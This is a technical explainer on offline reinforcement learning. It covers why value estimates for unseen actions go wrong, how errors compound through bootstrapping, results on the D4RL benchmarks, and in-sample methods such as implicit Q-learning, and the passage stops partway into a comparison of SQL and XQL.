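# Mild extrapolation in offline reinforcement learning: when it helps and when it misleads

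## What is learned from a fixed dataset, and what counts as an unseen action?

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that derives a rule for making decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. The learning program cannot try an action and observe what happens. The rule it produces may still call for actions that nobody took in the situation at hand, and the program can judge those actions only by estimates that a neural network extends from similar cases. Mild extrapolation means relying on such estimates only close to what the record contains. Mao, Wang and colleagues call this "mild generalization" in *Doubly Mild Generalization for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and argue that under certain conditions it improves on learning from recorded actions alone.

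People usually give up trial and error because it is impractical or unsafe. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (Shao, 2025) names autonomous driving, lending and medical treatment as fields where interaction is costly, dangerous or infeasible. Suppose a hospital wants a better rule for dosing a drug. An ordinary reinforcement learning program would begin by giving more or less random doses to find out which ones work, and no hospital could allow that. Offline reinforcement learning starts instead from the years of charts the hospital already has, which show each patient's condition, the dose the doctor chose and what followed.

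### States, actions and learned values

A state describes the situation at one moment. For a walking robot, it might be the angles and speeds of its joints. An action is what the decision-maker does in that state, such as the torque (turning force) that each motor applies. After each action, the decision-maker receives a reward, a number that expresses how good the immediate result was, and enters a new state. The standard theory assumes that the new state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that assigns an action, or a probability for each action, to every state.

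The goal is a policy with a high return, which is the weighted sum of all future rewards. A reward that arrives $t$ steps from now has weight $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026) describes $\gamma$ in terms of an effective horizon of $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the horizon is 100 steps, and a reward 100 steps away has a weight of about 0.37.

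The Q-function, written $Q(s,a)$, is the expected return after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following a given policy from then on. Anyone who had the correct Q-function of the best possible policy could act perfectly by choosing, in each state, the action with the highest value. Q-learning, the classic method for estimating that function, uses one-step experiences called transitions. Each transition consists of a state $s$, an action $a$, the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$, and each one triggers a Bellman update:

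$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

The update moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The sum in the bracket is the training target, and the learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. Suppose the old estimate is 40, the reward is 1, the best action in the next state has an estimated value of 50, $\gamma$ is 0.99 and $\alpha$ is 0.1. The target is then 50.5, and the estimate rises to 41.05. The 50 is itself an estimate from an earlier stage of the same learning process. Training one estimate towards another is called bootstrapping, and it lets a reward late in a sequence affect the values of much earlier actions.

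When there are too many states and actions for a table, a neural network replaces it. The network takes a state and an action and outputs a value, and training reduces the squared difference between that output and the target.

The update does not depend on how the action $a$ was chosen, so algorithms of this family can in principle learn from data collected by any policy, as Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) point out in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. In their experiments, however, the standard algorithms failed when trained on a fixed dataset, and the problem starts with the maximum over $a'$.

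### The dataset and the torque it lacks

An offline dataset is a list of transitions. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the actions in it, and the learning program usually has no description of that policy. It may be a mixture, such as several doctors or one robot controller at many stages of training. It may not be a policy in the strict sense, since people and hand-written controllers often act on what they remember as well as on the current state. The dataset does show how often each action occurs in each state, and Mao and colleagues call these frequencies the empirical behaviour policy.

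An action can be unseen even if the controller that collected the data could easily have chosen it. For example, a controller might aim for a torque of 0.50 with a little random noise added, and in a certain state happen to apply exactly 0.50. A torque of 0.51 would have been ordinary for this controller, but the dataset does not contain it for that state, so it is unseen. Papers often call such actions "out-of-distribution", which is misleading here because 0.51 lies well inside the distribution the controller drew from.

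If the only actions were left and right, a modest dataset could contain both for every state that matters. But torques, doses and magnet currents are real numbers, and as Fujimoto and colleagues note, a continuous action space with many dimensions cannot be sampled exhaustively. For example, a simulated four-legged robot that researchers often use as a test case has eight motorised joints. Even with only ten torque settings per joint, it would have 100 million possible actions in a single posture, while the usual datasets for this robot hold about one million transitions across all postures. Exact postures also rarely recur, so a typical recorded state comes with a single recorded action. Read literally, a rule that permitted only recorded actions would therefore leave nothing to choose in most states. Algorithms that follow such a rule avoid this problem because the network treats neighbouring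 states as nearly the same.

The term "unseen" covers both a torque of 0.51 where the dataset records 0.50 and a torque of −0.90 in the same posture, which might throw the robot on its back. Mild extrapolation depends on telling these apart. To do this, Mao and colleagues require every action their policy may consider to lie within a fixed small distance of some action that the dataset contains for that state.

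The network outputs values for the actions 0.51 and −0.90 as well as for the recorded action 0.50. Training applies the Bellman update only to recorded state-action pairs, but this also changes the values of other pairs because the same network weights produce them all. An update that raises the value at 0.50 will probably raise it at 0.51 too, while its effect at −0.90 is hard to predict. The dataset has no recorded outcome for checking the value at 0.51 or −0.90.

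### Unseen actions, unseen states, unseen tasks

An action can be new while the state is familiar, as with the torque of 0.51. The state can also be new. If the robot stumbles into a half-fallen posture that appears nowhere in the data, the value of every action there is a guess, even for torques that are common elsewhere in the data. Or the task can be new. If the data come from a robot rewarded for walking forwards and the engineers now want it to walk backwards, the recorded movements remain valid but the recorded rewards are for the wrong task. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024) studies a demanding version of this problem, in which the agent must cope with a new task or domain without any practice.

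Unseen actions and unseen states need separate treatment because they arise at different times. During training, the Q-function is evaluated on unseen actions but not on unseen states, because the next state $s'$ in every target comes from the dataset and only the action $a'$ may be missing from it. Mao and colleagues therefore leave unseen states out of their analysis of training.

Once the policy is in use, that protection is gone. *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how an action from outside the dataset may lead to a state where the value estimates are unreliable, and how errors compound when the next choice is based on those estimates. Limiting the distance between chosen and recorded actions restrains each step but does not directly limit how far a hundred steps can carry the robot from the data. States are also continuous, so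 nearly every posture of a working robot is strictly new, and, as with a new torque, that can be harmless or harmful.

### Where extrapolation enters

Extrapolation can enter through the training target. In the update above, suppose that the value of 50 belongs to the only recorded action in the next state, and that the network assigns 60 to an unseen action there. The maximum is then 60, so the target becomes 60.4 instead of 50.5. The network learns 60.4 as the value of a recorded pair, and the transitions that lead into that pair use the raised value in their own targets. This spreads useful information backwards through the data if the 60 was right and an error if it was wrong, and the maximum tends to favour overestimates.

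Unseen actions can also enter when the policy picks an action. When actions are continuous, no program can compare the values of all the actions in a state, so most algorithms train a second network, the actor, to output an action. Training shifts that output in whatever direction increases the Q-function. Unless the designer adds a constraint, this can move the output away from the recorded actions as easily as towards them.

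A wrong value that affects only the final choice of action leads to a bad decision in that state but doesn't change the learned values elsewhere. If the wrong value is used in a target, it corrupts other values during training, including values of recorded actions that could have been estimated accurately from the data. In many algorithms the same actor supplies $a'$ for the targets and later makes the decisions, so it is easy to overlook that these are separate roles. A designer can separate them, for instance by building targets from recorded actions alone and giving the final policy slightly more freedom to choose unrecorded actions.

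Ordinary reinforcement learning also extrapolates in both places, but it more often corrects the resulting errors. If the program overrates an action, it eventually tries that action, receives a lower reward than expected and lowers its estimate. Fujimoto and colleagues observe that such errors are never corrected offline, because no new data arrive.

### The D4RL tasks and their scores

Offline policies are hard to test for the same reason they are hard to train. The dataset doesn't show the results of unrecorded actions, so researchers must either run the policy or estimate its return statistically from the old data. In *D4RL*, Fu, Nachum and colleagues (2020) judged the statistical methods too unreliable for a benchmark. They cite a 2017 competition on advertising data in which, despite a dataset of unprecedented size, the top entries were statistically indistinguishable from the baseline.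 Their benchmark therefore pairs each fixed dataset with a simulator. The algorithm learns only from the dataset, and researchers then test the finished policy in the simulator.

Most work on mild extrapolation uses two groups of D4RL tasks. In one group, locomotion, a simulated body must move forward. Hopper has one leg, Walker2d has two, and HalfCheetah is a two-dimensional running animal. Each body has several datasets, which differ in the quality of the recorded behaviour.

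| Locomotion dataset | Origin of the data | Transitions in the 2020 release |
|---|---|---|
| random | a policy with random initial weights | 1 million |
| medium | a policy whose training stopped early | 1 million |
| medium-replay | everything recorded while training the medium policy | about 100,000 to 200,000 |
| medium-expert | medium and expert data in equal parts | 2 million |

A medium dataset records a steady but mediocre gait, and an algorithm can improve on it only by recombining the better segments or by taking actions near the recorded ones. The replay data are smaller but more varied because they come from many successive versions of one policy.

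AntMaze puts a four-legged robot with eight joints (the "ant") in a maze of one of three sizes (umaze, medium or large). The reward is 1 on reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. A route planner and a trained walking policy produced the data. In the simplest of the six datasets, the ant walks from a fixed start to a fixed goal. In the "diverse" datasets both start and goal are random, and in the "play" datasets they come from hand-picked lists, which need not include the goal used in the final test. The data may therefore contain a walk from A to B and another from B to C but none from A to C. Fu and colleagues call joining such pieces stitching, and they stress that it relies on portions of existing trajectories, not on generalisation beyond the dataset. Bootstrapping joins the pieces by carrying the value of the goal back through B. A long maze needs many such steps, and each can spread an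 error in the targets.

Returns on different tasks have different scales, so D4RL converts them to a normalised score:

$$\text{normalised score} = 100 \times \frac{\text{return} - \text{random return}}{\text{expert return} - \text{random return}}$$

A policy that acts at random scores 0 and a reference expert scores 100. On Hopper, the expert's return is about 3,234 and the random return is about −20, so a policy that earns 923.5 scores 29.0. Scores can exceed 100 because the reference expert is just a good policy that someone trained earlier. The score uses undiscounted returns, although the algorithms maximise discounted ones. For AntMaze, the score is effectively a success rate. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts how often the ant reaches the goal in 100 test episodes.

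D4RL remains the default benchmark. For example, *Model-based Offline RL via Robust Value-Aware Model Learning* (2026) reports results on its four types of locomotion data and all six AntMaze datasets. But the original files depend on unmaintained simulator software, so Younis, Perez-Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Minari*, regenerated AntMaze and other datasets on current software. They also offer new locomotion datasets with stronger experts, whose returns are 1.34 times those of D4RL's reference on HalfCheetah and 1.49 times on Walker2d. A score of 100 on these new datasets therefore represents a better policy than a score of 100 on D4RL.

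Scores can change a lot even when the task name stays the same. Plain imitation of the recorded actions scored 0 on the medium "play" maze in the 2020 paper and 36.7 on the regenerated version. The data and code had changed, and Younis and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each training run, which raises every method's score somewhat. The increase is therefore not evidence of progress in algorithms. A comparison between two methods needs the same version of the data and the same way of choosing which checkpoint to report.

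## Why do learned values go wrong for unseen actions?

Training never checks the network's values at unseen actions, so those values can be badly wrong. Fujimoto and colleagues call such mistakes extrapolation error and attribute much of it to a lack of data near the action in question. Values at recorded actions can also be wrong. When outcomes depend on chance, a few recorded next states may not reflect the true probabilities. The network also fits best where the behaviour policy went often, which may not be where the new policy goes. Mild extrapolation mainly addresses the lack of nearby data, by keeping the policy where such data exists.

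Such an error can make a value too high or too low. The program uses the highest value it can find, so it tends to pick values that are too high. If it used the values of unseen actions at random, the two kinds of error might roughly cancel out.

### How the maximum favours overestimates

Suppose the next state offers ten actions, each truly worth 50, and the network's estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 5. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages about 57.7. With 100 actions, the highest would average about 62.5. This effect is called maximisation bias. Errors and a choice among the estimates are enough to cause it, even if the network has no tendency towards optimism. An actor network trained to maximise the Q-function over a continuous range of actions has far more than 100 candidates.

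Underestimating an unseen action's value does less damage than overestimating it. The program does not choose an underestimated action, so the low value stays out of the targets, and at worst the program misses a good action. An overestimate enters the targets and raises the values of recorded actions. Because the weights are shared, the values of unseen actions rise too, which makes the next target higher again. Mao and colleagues describe this as a cycle in which bootstrapping and generalisation reinforce each other.

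### A loop with one state

An example with one state shows how large an effect this cycle can have. The action recorded in the dataset earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, so with a discount factor of 0.99 its true value is $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. A similar action that is not in the dataset also earns a reward of 1 and leads back to the same state, so its true value is also 100.

Instead of a neural network, the learner has a single weight $w$. It describes the recorded action by the feature 1 and the unseen action by the feature $c$, and it predicts the values $w$ and $cw$. The target uses the larger of the two. If $c$ is above 1 and $w$ is positive, that is always the unseen action, and the update becomes

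$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(1 + 0.99\,c\,w - w)$$

The weight stops changing when $w = 1/(1 - 0.99c)$, provided that $0.99c$ is below 1. Starting from $w = 0$ with a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for the recorded action develops as follows:

| Feature of the unseen action | $0.99c$ | After 1,000 updates | After 5,000 updates | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c = 1.00$ | 0.9900 | 63 | 99 | 100 |
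| $c = 1.01$ | 0.9999 | 99.5 | 488 | 10,000 |
| $c = 1.03$ | 1.0197 | 313 | about 950,000 | none, it diverges |

With $c = 1.01$, the learner overrates the unseen action by only 1% relative to the recorded one, yet the final estimate is a hundred times too high. The estimate passes the correct value shortly after the thousandth update and keeps climbing. With $c = 1.03$, every update raises the target by more than it raises the prediction, so the gap between them never stops growing. If $c$ were below 1, the maximum would be the recorded action's value, and the estimate would settle at 100.

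The training loss gives no warning in the case that settles. At $w = 10{,}000$ the prediction for the recorded action equals its target exactly, so the loss is zero. The inconsistency is all at the unseen action, where the prediction is 10,100 and a proper Bellman update would give 10,000. No training step ever makes that comparison. Kumar, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction*, express the general accumulation as an inequality:

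$$\zeta_k(s,a) \le \delta_k(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\zeta_{k-1}(s',a')\right]$$

Here $\zeta_k$ is the total error of the value estimate after round $k$, and $\delta_k$ is the new error from that round, the difference between the estimate and what a correct Bellman update would have produced. The total error is at most the new error plus the discounted error inherited from the next state. In the loop, a new error of 100 in every round at the unseen action builds up to $100/(1-0.99) = 10{,}000$. Training keeps $\delta_k$ small only at recorded actions.

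In this example, the learned values grow without limit once $c$ reaches $1/0.99$, or about 1.0101. A discount factor of 0.95 would raise that threshold to about 1.053, and the learner with $c = 1.03$ would then settle at a finite value of 46.5, still well above the true value of 20. Lowering the discount factor weakens the feedback but gives distant rewards less weight. Blending the recorded action's prediction into the target also weakens the feedback. The exact threshold doesn't carry over to real networks, which have many weights and are trained on many recorded transitions that pull the values back towards the data.

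### The experiments of 2019

Fujimoto and colleagues showed this failure on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. They used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), a standard algorithm that trains a Q-network and an actor together. In each of three tests, one DDPG agent supplied the data and a second learned from that data without interacting with the simulator.

| Test | Data for the offline agent |
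|---|---|
| Final buffer | everything an agent recorded in 1 million training steps, with strong random noise (standard deviation 0.5) on its actions |
| Concurrent | the growing record of an agent in training, with noise of 0.1; both agents learn from it at the same time |
| Imitation | 1 million transitions from a fully trained agent |

The offline agent did much worse than the agent that supplied the data in all three tests, and its value estimates were unstable or diverged. Diverse data did not prevent this in the final-buffer test, and neither did expert data in another test. Trained only on expert behaviour, the agent soon moved to actions the expert never took, its value estimates rose sharply, and it failed to learn. Expert data contain few mistakes, so they provide little evidence to correct an estimate that wrongly ranks another torque above the expert's.

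The concurrent test also shows most directly why online learning can recover from overestimates. Both agents used the same algorithm and trained on the same transitions, but only the online agent chose the actions that produced them. It tried the torques it overrated, so the data corrected its mistakes. The same data did not correct the offline agent's mistakes, and that agent performed worse in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that an overestimate can even be useful online, because it leads the agent to explore what it does not know.

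Kumar and colleagues tested whether more data would help by training soft actor-critic, another standard algorithm, on varying amounts of expert data for HalfCheetah. The returns were negative while the learned values were large and positive, and adding samples did not close the gap. The problem therefore differs from ordinary overfitting, which more data usually reduces. Kumar and colleagues call it bootstrapping error because it comes from targets that contain the values of actions outside the training distribution.

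They also compared datasets of 1 million transitions from a completely random policy and from a near-optimal one, with five runs each. TD3, a refinement of DDPG, had no protection against unseen actions. It often did well on the random data but failed on the near-optimal data. A uniformly random policy gives every action the same probability, so its data cover the full range of torques, even though almost every torque is still unseen in any exact posture. The result suggests that relying on unseen actions does not by itself cause failure, but does when the data contain nothing comparable for the network to learn from. The comparison does not isolate this effect, since random and expert policies also visit different states and earn very different rewards.

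The failure also occurs with discrete actions. Off-policy algorithms performed poorly on Atari video games, where the player chooses from a short list of moves. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that existing methods trained on data from a single policy performed worse than that policy, and that the best-performing methods were also the ones with stable value estimates.

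### Divergence as self-excitation

These experiments established that values blow up but not what decides whether they will. Yue, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding, Predicting and Better Resolving Q-Value Divergence in Offline-RL*, traced the answer to a quantity that researchers can compute during training. Their tool is the neural tangent kernel, which measures how strongly a small training step at one input moves the network's output at another. For a network $f$ with weights $\theta$ it is

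$$k(x,x') = \langle \nabla_\theta f(x),\, \nabla_\theta f(x') \rangle$$

Take one recorded state-action pair $x$, and let $x^*$ be the next state together with the action that the policy chooses there. A training step that raises the value at $x$ also raises the target, through $x^*$. The target runs away from the prediction if

$$\gamma\, k(x^*,x) > k(x,x)$$

In the one-state loop, $k(x,x)$ is 1 and $k(x^*,x)$ is $c$, so this is the condition $0.99c > 1$ again. Yue and colleagues call the process self-excitation. For a whole dataset, the two kernel values become matrices. $G(X,X)$ holds the influence of recorded pairs on one another, and $G(X^*,X)$ their influence on the pairs that supply the targets. If $u$ is the list of gaps between predictions and targets, a small training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes it to

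$$(I + \eta A)\,u, \qquad A = \gamma\, G(X^*,X) - G(X,X)$$

The gaps grow without limit if $A$ has an eigenvalue with a positive real part, because some pattern of gaps then reinforces itself. Ordinary supervised learning has fixed targets, so the first term of $A$ is missing and the remaining term can only shrink the gaps or leave them unchanged.

Yue and colleagues tested the criterion by training with different discount factors. They counted a run as divergent once its predicted value exceeded one million. The divergent runs were those with a positive largest eigenvalue. For a two-layer network trained with plain gradient descent, the theory also predicts when a run will crash. They used steps 450 to 500 of one run to predict a breakdown at step 605, and the values became undefined at that step. For Adam, a commonly used optimiser, the theory predicts slower growth, and the values of a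 three-layer network rose with the cube of training time, as predicted.

A negative eigenvalue doesn't guarantee that the values are right. The loop with $c = 1.01$ passes this test, since $0.99 \times 1.01 - 1 = -0.0001$, but its values converge to a level a hundred times too high. Overestimation can therefore lead a policy badly wrong even when the values don't diverge.

### What layer normalisation changes

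A training step at a recorded action can change the value of a distant action more than the value of the recorded action itself. Yue and colleagues mapped the kernel of a two-layer network over a plane of inputs and found that a small change in the output at (0.1, 0.2) came with a change about 4.5 times as large at (4, 4). This happens because these networks are usually built from ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Far from the data, a network of such units behaves like a straight line, so a slight change in slope near the data becomes a large shift further out. In divergent runs, the policy's actions drifted to the edge of the permitted range.

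In that map, the coupling was weakest near the reference point, which supports staying close to recorded actions. Staying close does not by itself rule out divergence, though, since an excess of little more than 1% was enough to cause it in the one-state loop.

Layer normalisation weakens the coupling by rescaling the signals within a layer, separately for each input, to a fixed mean and spread. The signals therefore can't keep growing as actions get more distant. In the same map with layer normalisation, the influence of a training step peaked at the reference point and faded with distance.

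On Walker2d's medium-expert data, layer normalisation kept both the eigenvalue and the learned values under control in a version of TD3 with no policy constraint. Weight normalisation, which rescales the weights instead of the signals, also helped. Dropout and weight decay, two common remedies for overfitting, made little difference. Batch normalisation, which computes its scaling from a whole batch of inputs, worked at first, but the values later swung widely, possibly because recorded and policy-chosen actions shared the same statistics.

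Yue and colleagues trained Diffusion-QL, an algorithm that penalises departures from the recorded actions, on a large AntMaze maze and varied the strength of the penalty. With a weak penalty, the ant reached a decent score before the values diverged and the score fell to zero. With a penalty twenty times as strong, the policy copied the mediocre data too closely to get out of the maze. Layer normalisation made the weak penalty workable. Across the six AntMaze datasets, it raised the average score at the end of training from 29.6 to 80.8. The best score during training rose much less, from 75.4 to 87.4, so most of the gain came from preventing the late collapse of policies that were already good.

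Layer normalisation did not make up for missing data. When Yue and colleagues kept a random 1% of the transitions in nine locomotion datasets, values diverged in every algorithm they tried, including those that constrain the policy or lower doubtful values. Random deletion breaks up the recorded sequences, so the data often include a next state but no action taken from it that could help estimate its value. Layer normalisation raised conservative Q-learning's total score across the nine tasks from 50 to 300, an average of only about 33 per task. On the full datasets, normalisation made little difference.

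Fresh data do not always stop the feedback either, because an agent can correct its mistakes by trying them out only if its values stay usable for long enough. Yue and colleagues also ran soft actor-critic online, without the slowly updated copy of the Q-network that normally supplies the targets. Its scores on Hopper and Walker stayed near zero until they added layer normalisation.

### Optimisers and later work

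The 2023 analysis leaves out both policy constraints and those slowly updated copies. It also assumes that, after some point in training, the chosen actions stop changing and the kernel keeps a constant direction. Yue and colleagues observed both in their runs but could not fully explain them. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) cautions that kernel analysis usually relies on assumptions that conflict with common reinforcement learning practice. The correct forecast of a crash at step 605 is good evidence that the approximation held in that run, but not that it holds in every training set-up.

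*AdamO* (Qiao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) brought the theory closer to practice by including Adam, which averages past gradients and gives every weight its own step size. An earlier result for Adam by Yue and colleagues used the same matrix $A$ as for plain gradient descent. In the new analysis, the step sizes are part of the matrix, so changing the optimiser can make a stable run unstable. In the loop example, which has a single weight, changing the optimiser could change only the speed. The new criterion still describes a late phase of training in which the chosen actions and the kernel have stopped changing.

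Qiao and colleagues compared two runs of TD3+BC, which adds an imitation term to TD3 to keep the actor near recorded actions. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, the criterion indicated stability and training converged. On a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, with data from human demonstrations, the criterion crossed into the unstable range, the loss exploded and the policy performed poorly. Both runs included the imitation term, so penalising the actor for leaving the data does not by itself break the feedback. Their modified optimiser, AdamO, keeps the network's weight matrices closer to orthogonal, which limits how unevenly they stretch different inputs. Qiao and colleagues report that it gives steadier training and higher returns with a range of offline algorithms. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still treats overestimation as an active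 problem, because the learned policy inevitably queries unfamiliar actions and the errors there push the values up.

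## What is gained and lost by using only recorded actions?

The runaway overestimation in the previous section came from training targets that contained the values of unseen actions. A learner can avoid this by building every target from recorded actions, an approach called in-sample learning. In the one-state loop, the target would then use the recorded action's value $w$ instead of $cw$, so the estimate would settle at the correct value of 100 whatever the unseen action's feature $c$ was.

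### One step of improvement

The simplest version replaces the maximum in the Bellman target with $Q(s',a')$, where $a'$ is the action the recorded controller took in state $s'$, so the target becomes $r + \gamma Q(s',a')$. The network learns the value of the behaviour policy, which is the return from taking action $a$ now and following the recorded controller afterwards. The program then improves the policy only once, by favouring high-value actions while staying near the data.

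*Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) compared a single step of policy improvement with algorithms that then evaluate the improved policy and improve it again. All the methods used the same code and the same kind of penalty for leaving the behaviour policy. On Hopper's medium data, one step scored 83.3, several full rounds scored 53.0, and constant alternation between evaluation and improvement scored 54.2.

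They also tried three ways of making the single step. Weighted imitation uses only recorded actions. The other two evaluate the Q-function at actions sampled from a model of the behaviour policy or from the new policy, so they extrapolate, but only after value learning has finished.

Part of the trouble with repeated improvement is that every round uses the same data. Let $\varepsilon(s,a)$ be the error that training leaves in the Bellman equation at a state-action pair, and suppose for simplicity that it is the same for every policy. The learned values are then

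$$\hat{Q}^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \varepsilon(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

Errors in the Q-function act like extra reward, and each round of policy improvement produces a policy that collects more of it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues trained separate Q-functions on held-out data, and these did not show the same overestimation.

Repeating policy evaluation and improvement helps when the data cover the actions broadly. On HalfCheetah's random data, a single improvement step scored 6.9, while constantly alternating between evaluation and improvement scored 16.3. However, the single step scored higher when a small share of medium-quality trajectories was added.

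Goo and Niekum (2021), in *You Only Evaluate Once*, present a similar method as a baseline because it is unlikely to converge to an optimal policy. Its values are calculated as if the old behaviour continues after the first action. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, show how this hurts performance in a small U-shaped maze, using a dataset of one optimal trajectory and 99 random ones. Since the behaviour policy mostly wanders, the one-step values fade too quickly with distance from the goal, and the resulting policy is poor. On D4RL's two large AntMaze datasets, the one-step method scored 0.

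### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov and colleagues wanted targets that assume the agent behaves well later but use only recorded actions. Their algorithm, implicit Q-learning (IQL), adds a second network $V(s)$, which estimates a state's value if the agent picks one of the better recorded actions there.

Suppose a state has two equally frequent recorded actions with learned values 0 and 10. One-step learning would value the state at their average, 5, and a maximum would value it at 10. IQL chooses a number in between, called an expectile, by minimising an asymmetric squared error:

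$$L_\tau(u) = |\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2, \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

The symbol $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. An action worth more than $V$ therefore has weight $\tau$, and an action worth less has weight $1-\tau$. For the values 0 and 10, the expected loss is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tau(10-V)^2 + (1-\tau)V^2\right]$$

Setting the derivative of the expectile loss to zero gives $\tau(10-V) = (1-\tau)V$, so $V = 10\tau$. The expectile is 7 for $\tau = 0.7$ and 9 for $\tau = 0.9$. At $\tau = 0.5$ it is the mean.

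A good but rare action also raises $V$ less than it would if $V$ were a true maximum. If only one recorded action in ten is worth 10 and the rest are worth 0, the 0.9 expectile is 5, and $\tau$ has to rise to 0.99 before $V$ reaches 9.2.

Training alternates between two losses, both averaged over the dataset:

$$\mathcal{L}_V = \mathbb{E}\left[L_\tau\big(Q(s,a) - V(s)\big)\right]$$

$$\mathcal{L}_Q = \mathbb{E}\left[\big(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a)\big)^2\right]$$

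In an earlier example, an unseen action valued at 60 raised a target from 50.5 to 60.4. In IQL, $V(s')$ would be 50, the value of the only recorded action there, and the target would stay at 50.5. The value of 60 might still be wrong, but training would not use it.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that $V$ never decreases as $\tau$ rises and that it approaches the value of the best action the data support as $\tau$ approaches 1. The proof assumes that both losses reach their exact minimum. In the U-shaped maze, IQL with $\tau = 0.95$ came close to the true optimal values. On the two large AntMaze datasets, IQL scored 39.6 and 47.5.

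### From values to a policy

The two losses produce values but no policy. IQL obtains one by advantage-weighted regression, a form of imitation that copies better actions more strongly. It trains the policy $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{\beta\,(Q(s,a)-V(s))}\,\log \pi(a|s)\right]$$

The difference $Q - V$ is an action's advantage over the state's value. With $\beta = 0$, every recorded action has the same weight and the policy imitates the data. For two actions with values 0 and 10, $\beta = 0.1$ gives the better action $e^{1} \approx 2.7$ times the weight of the worse one, so the policy should choose it 73% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the ratio is about 22,000 and the policy almost never chooses the worse action.

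This step never evaluates $Q$ at an unseen action either, but the policy it produces can still output an unseen action. Kostrikov and colleagues use a Gaussian policy, which spreads its choices around a single central torque. Suppose the better action is a torque of 0.5 and the worse one is −0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the best-fitting centre is their weighted average, 0.23. The dataset does not contain that torque for that state, and it may be worse than both recorded actions.

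In IQL, the policy doesn't affect the learned values, so researchers can change how they extract the policy without changing value learning. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style account, presents IQL with its original weighted imitation. *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) also lists an alternative that trains the actor to maximize the Q-function directly, with an imitation term to keep it near the data. This alternative does evaluate unseen actions, but only when training the actor, not when computing the value targets.

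### Lucky transitions

IQL needs two value networks because a high expectile can reflect either a good action or a lucky outcome. If an action leads half the time to a state worth 10 and half the time to a state worth 0, it is worth 5, ignoring rewards and discounting, and a safe alternative worth 6 is better. A single network that fitted the 0.9 expectile directly to the targets would value the risky action at 9 and rank it above the safe one. In IQL, the Q-network averages over outcomes with an ordinary squared error and values the risky action at 5. $V$ then takes an expectile of these Q-values over actions only.

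The averaging works if the dataset shows several outcomes of the same action in the same state. With continuous states, it usually shows only one outcome, and *Offline RL with No OOD Actions* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) points out that practical updates rely on a single sampled next state. If the Q-network fits each outcome closely, it gives the gamble a value of 10 in one posture and 0 in an almost identical one. A smoother $V$ that covers both postures then returns 9 at $\tau = 0.9$, and the policy imitates the gambles that happened to succeed. A lower expectile or a Q-network that averages over similar cases reduces the error. The problem does not arise when the outcome of an action is certain.

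Estimation errors can be mistaken for luck in the same way. If many recorded actions are all worth 50 and the errors in their learned values are normally distributed with standard deviation 5, the 0.7 expectile of the learned values is about 51.7 and the 0.9 expectile is about 54.3. Maximisation bias therefore occurs even when only recorded actions are used, although training can at least correct their values.

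In theory, $\tau$ should be close to 1, but Xu and colleagues note that a larger value can do worse in practice. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that a high expectile cut IQL's total return by 16.2%. Lucky outcomes in the data need not be the reason, since a high expectile is also harder to optimise, and leaving out reward normalisation reduced the return slightly more. Kostrikov and colleagues used 0.7 for locomotion and 0.9 for AntMaze, where joining pieces of trajectories requires value estimates closer to the maximum.

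### SQL and XQL

Two later methods keep IQL's Q-update and change how $V$ summarises the recorded actions. Xu and colleagues start from a reward with a penalty of strength $\kappa$ for departing from the behaviour policy, and derive the loss for $V$ from that. One choice of penalty leads to sparse Q-learning (SQL):

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}(z>0)\,z^2 + \frac{V(s)}{\kappa}\right], \qquad z = 1 + \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{2\kappa}$$

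If an action's value is more than $2\kappa$ below $V$, $z$ is negative and the action drops out of the first term, so how much worse it is doesn't affect $V$. In IQL, the worse an action is, the further it pulls $V$ down.

Extreme Q-learning (XQL), which Garg, Hejna and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Extreme Q-Learning*, assumes that errors in the values follow a Gumbel distribution, the bell-like but lopsided curve that describes the largest of many random numbers. The matching loss is

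$$\mathbb{E}\left[e^{(Q(s,a)-V(s))/\kappa} - \frac{Q(s,a)-V(s)}{\kappa} - 1\right]$$

and its minimum is $V = \kappa \log \mathbb{E}[e^{Q/\kappa}]$, a soft maximum that approaches the true one as $\kappa$ shrinks. Xu and colleagues reached the same objective independently from a different penalty. Applying the three formulas to small sets of recorded values shows how they differ:

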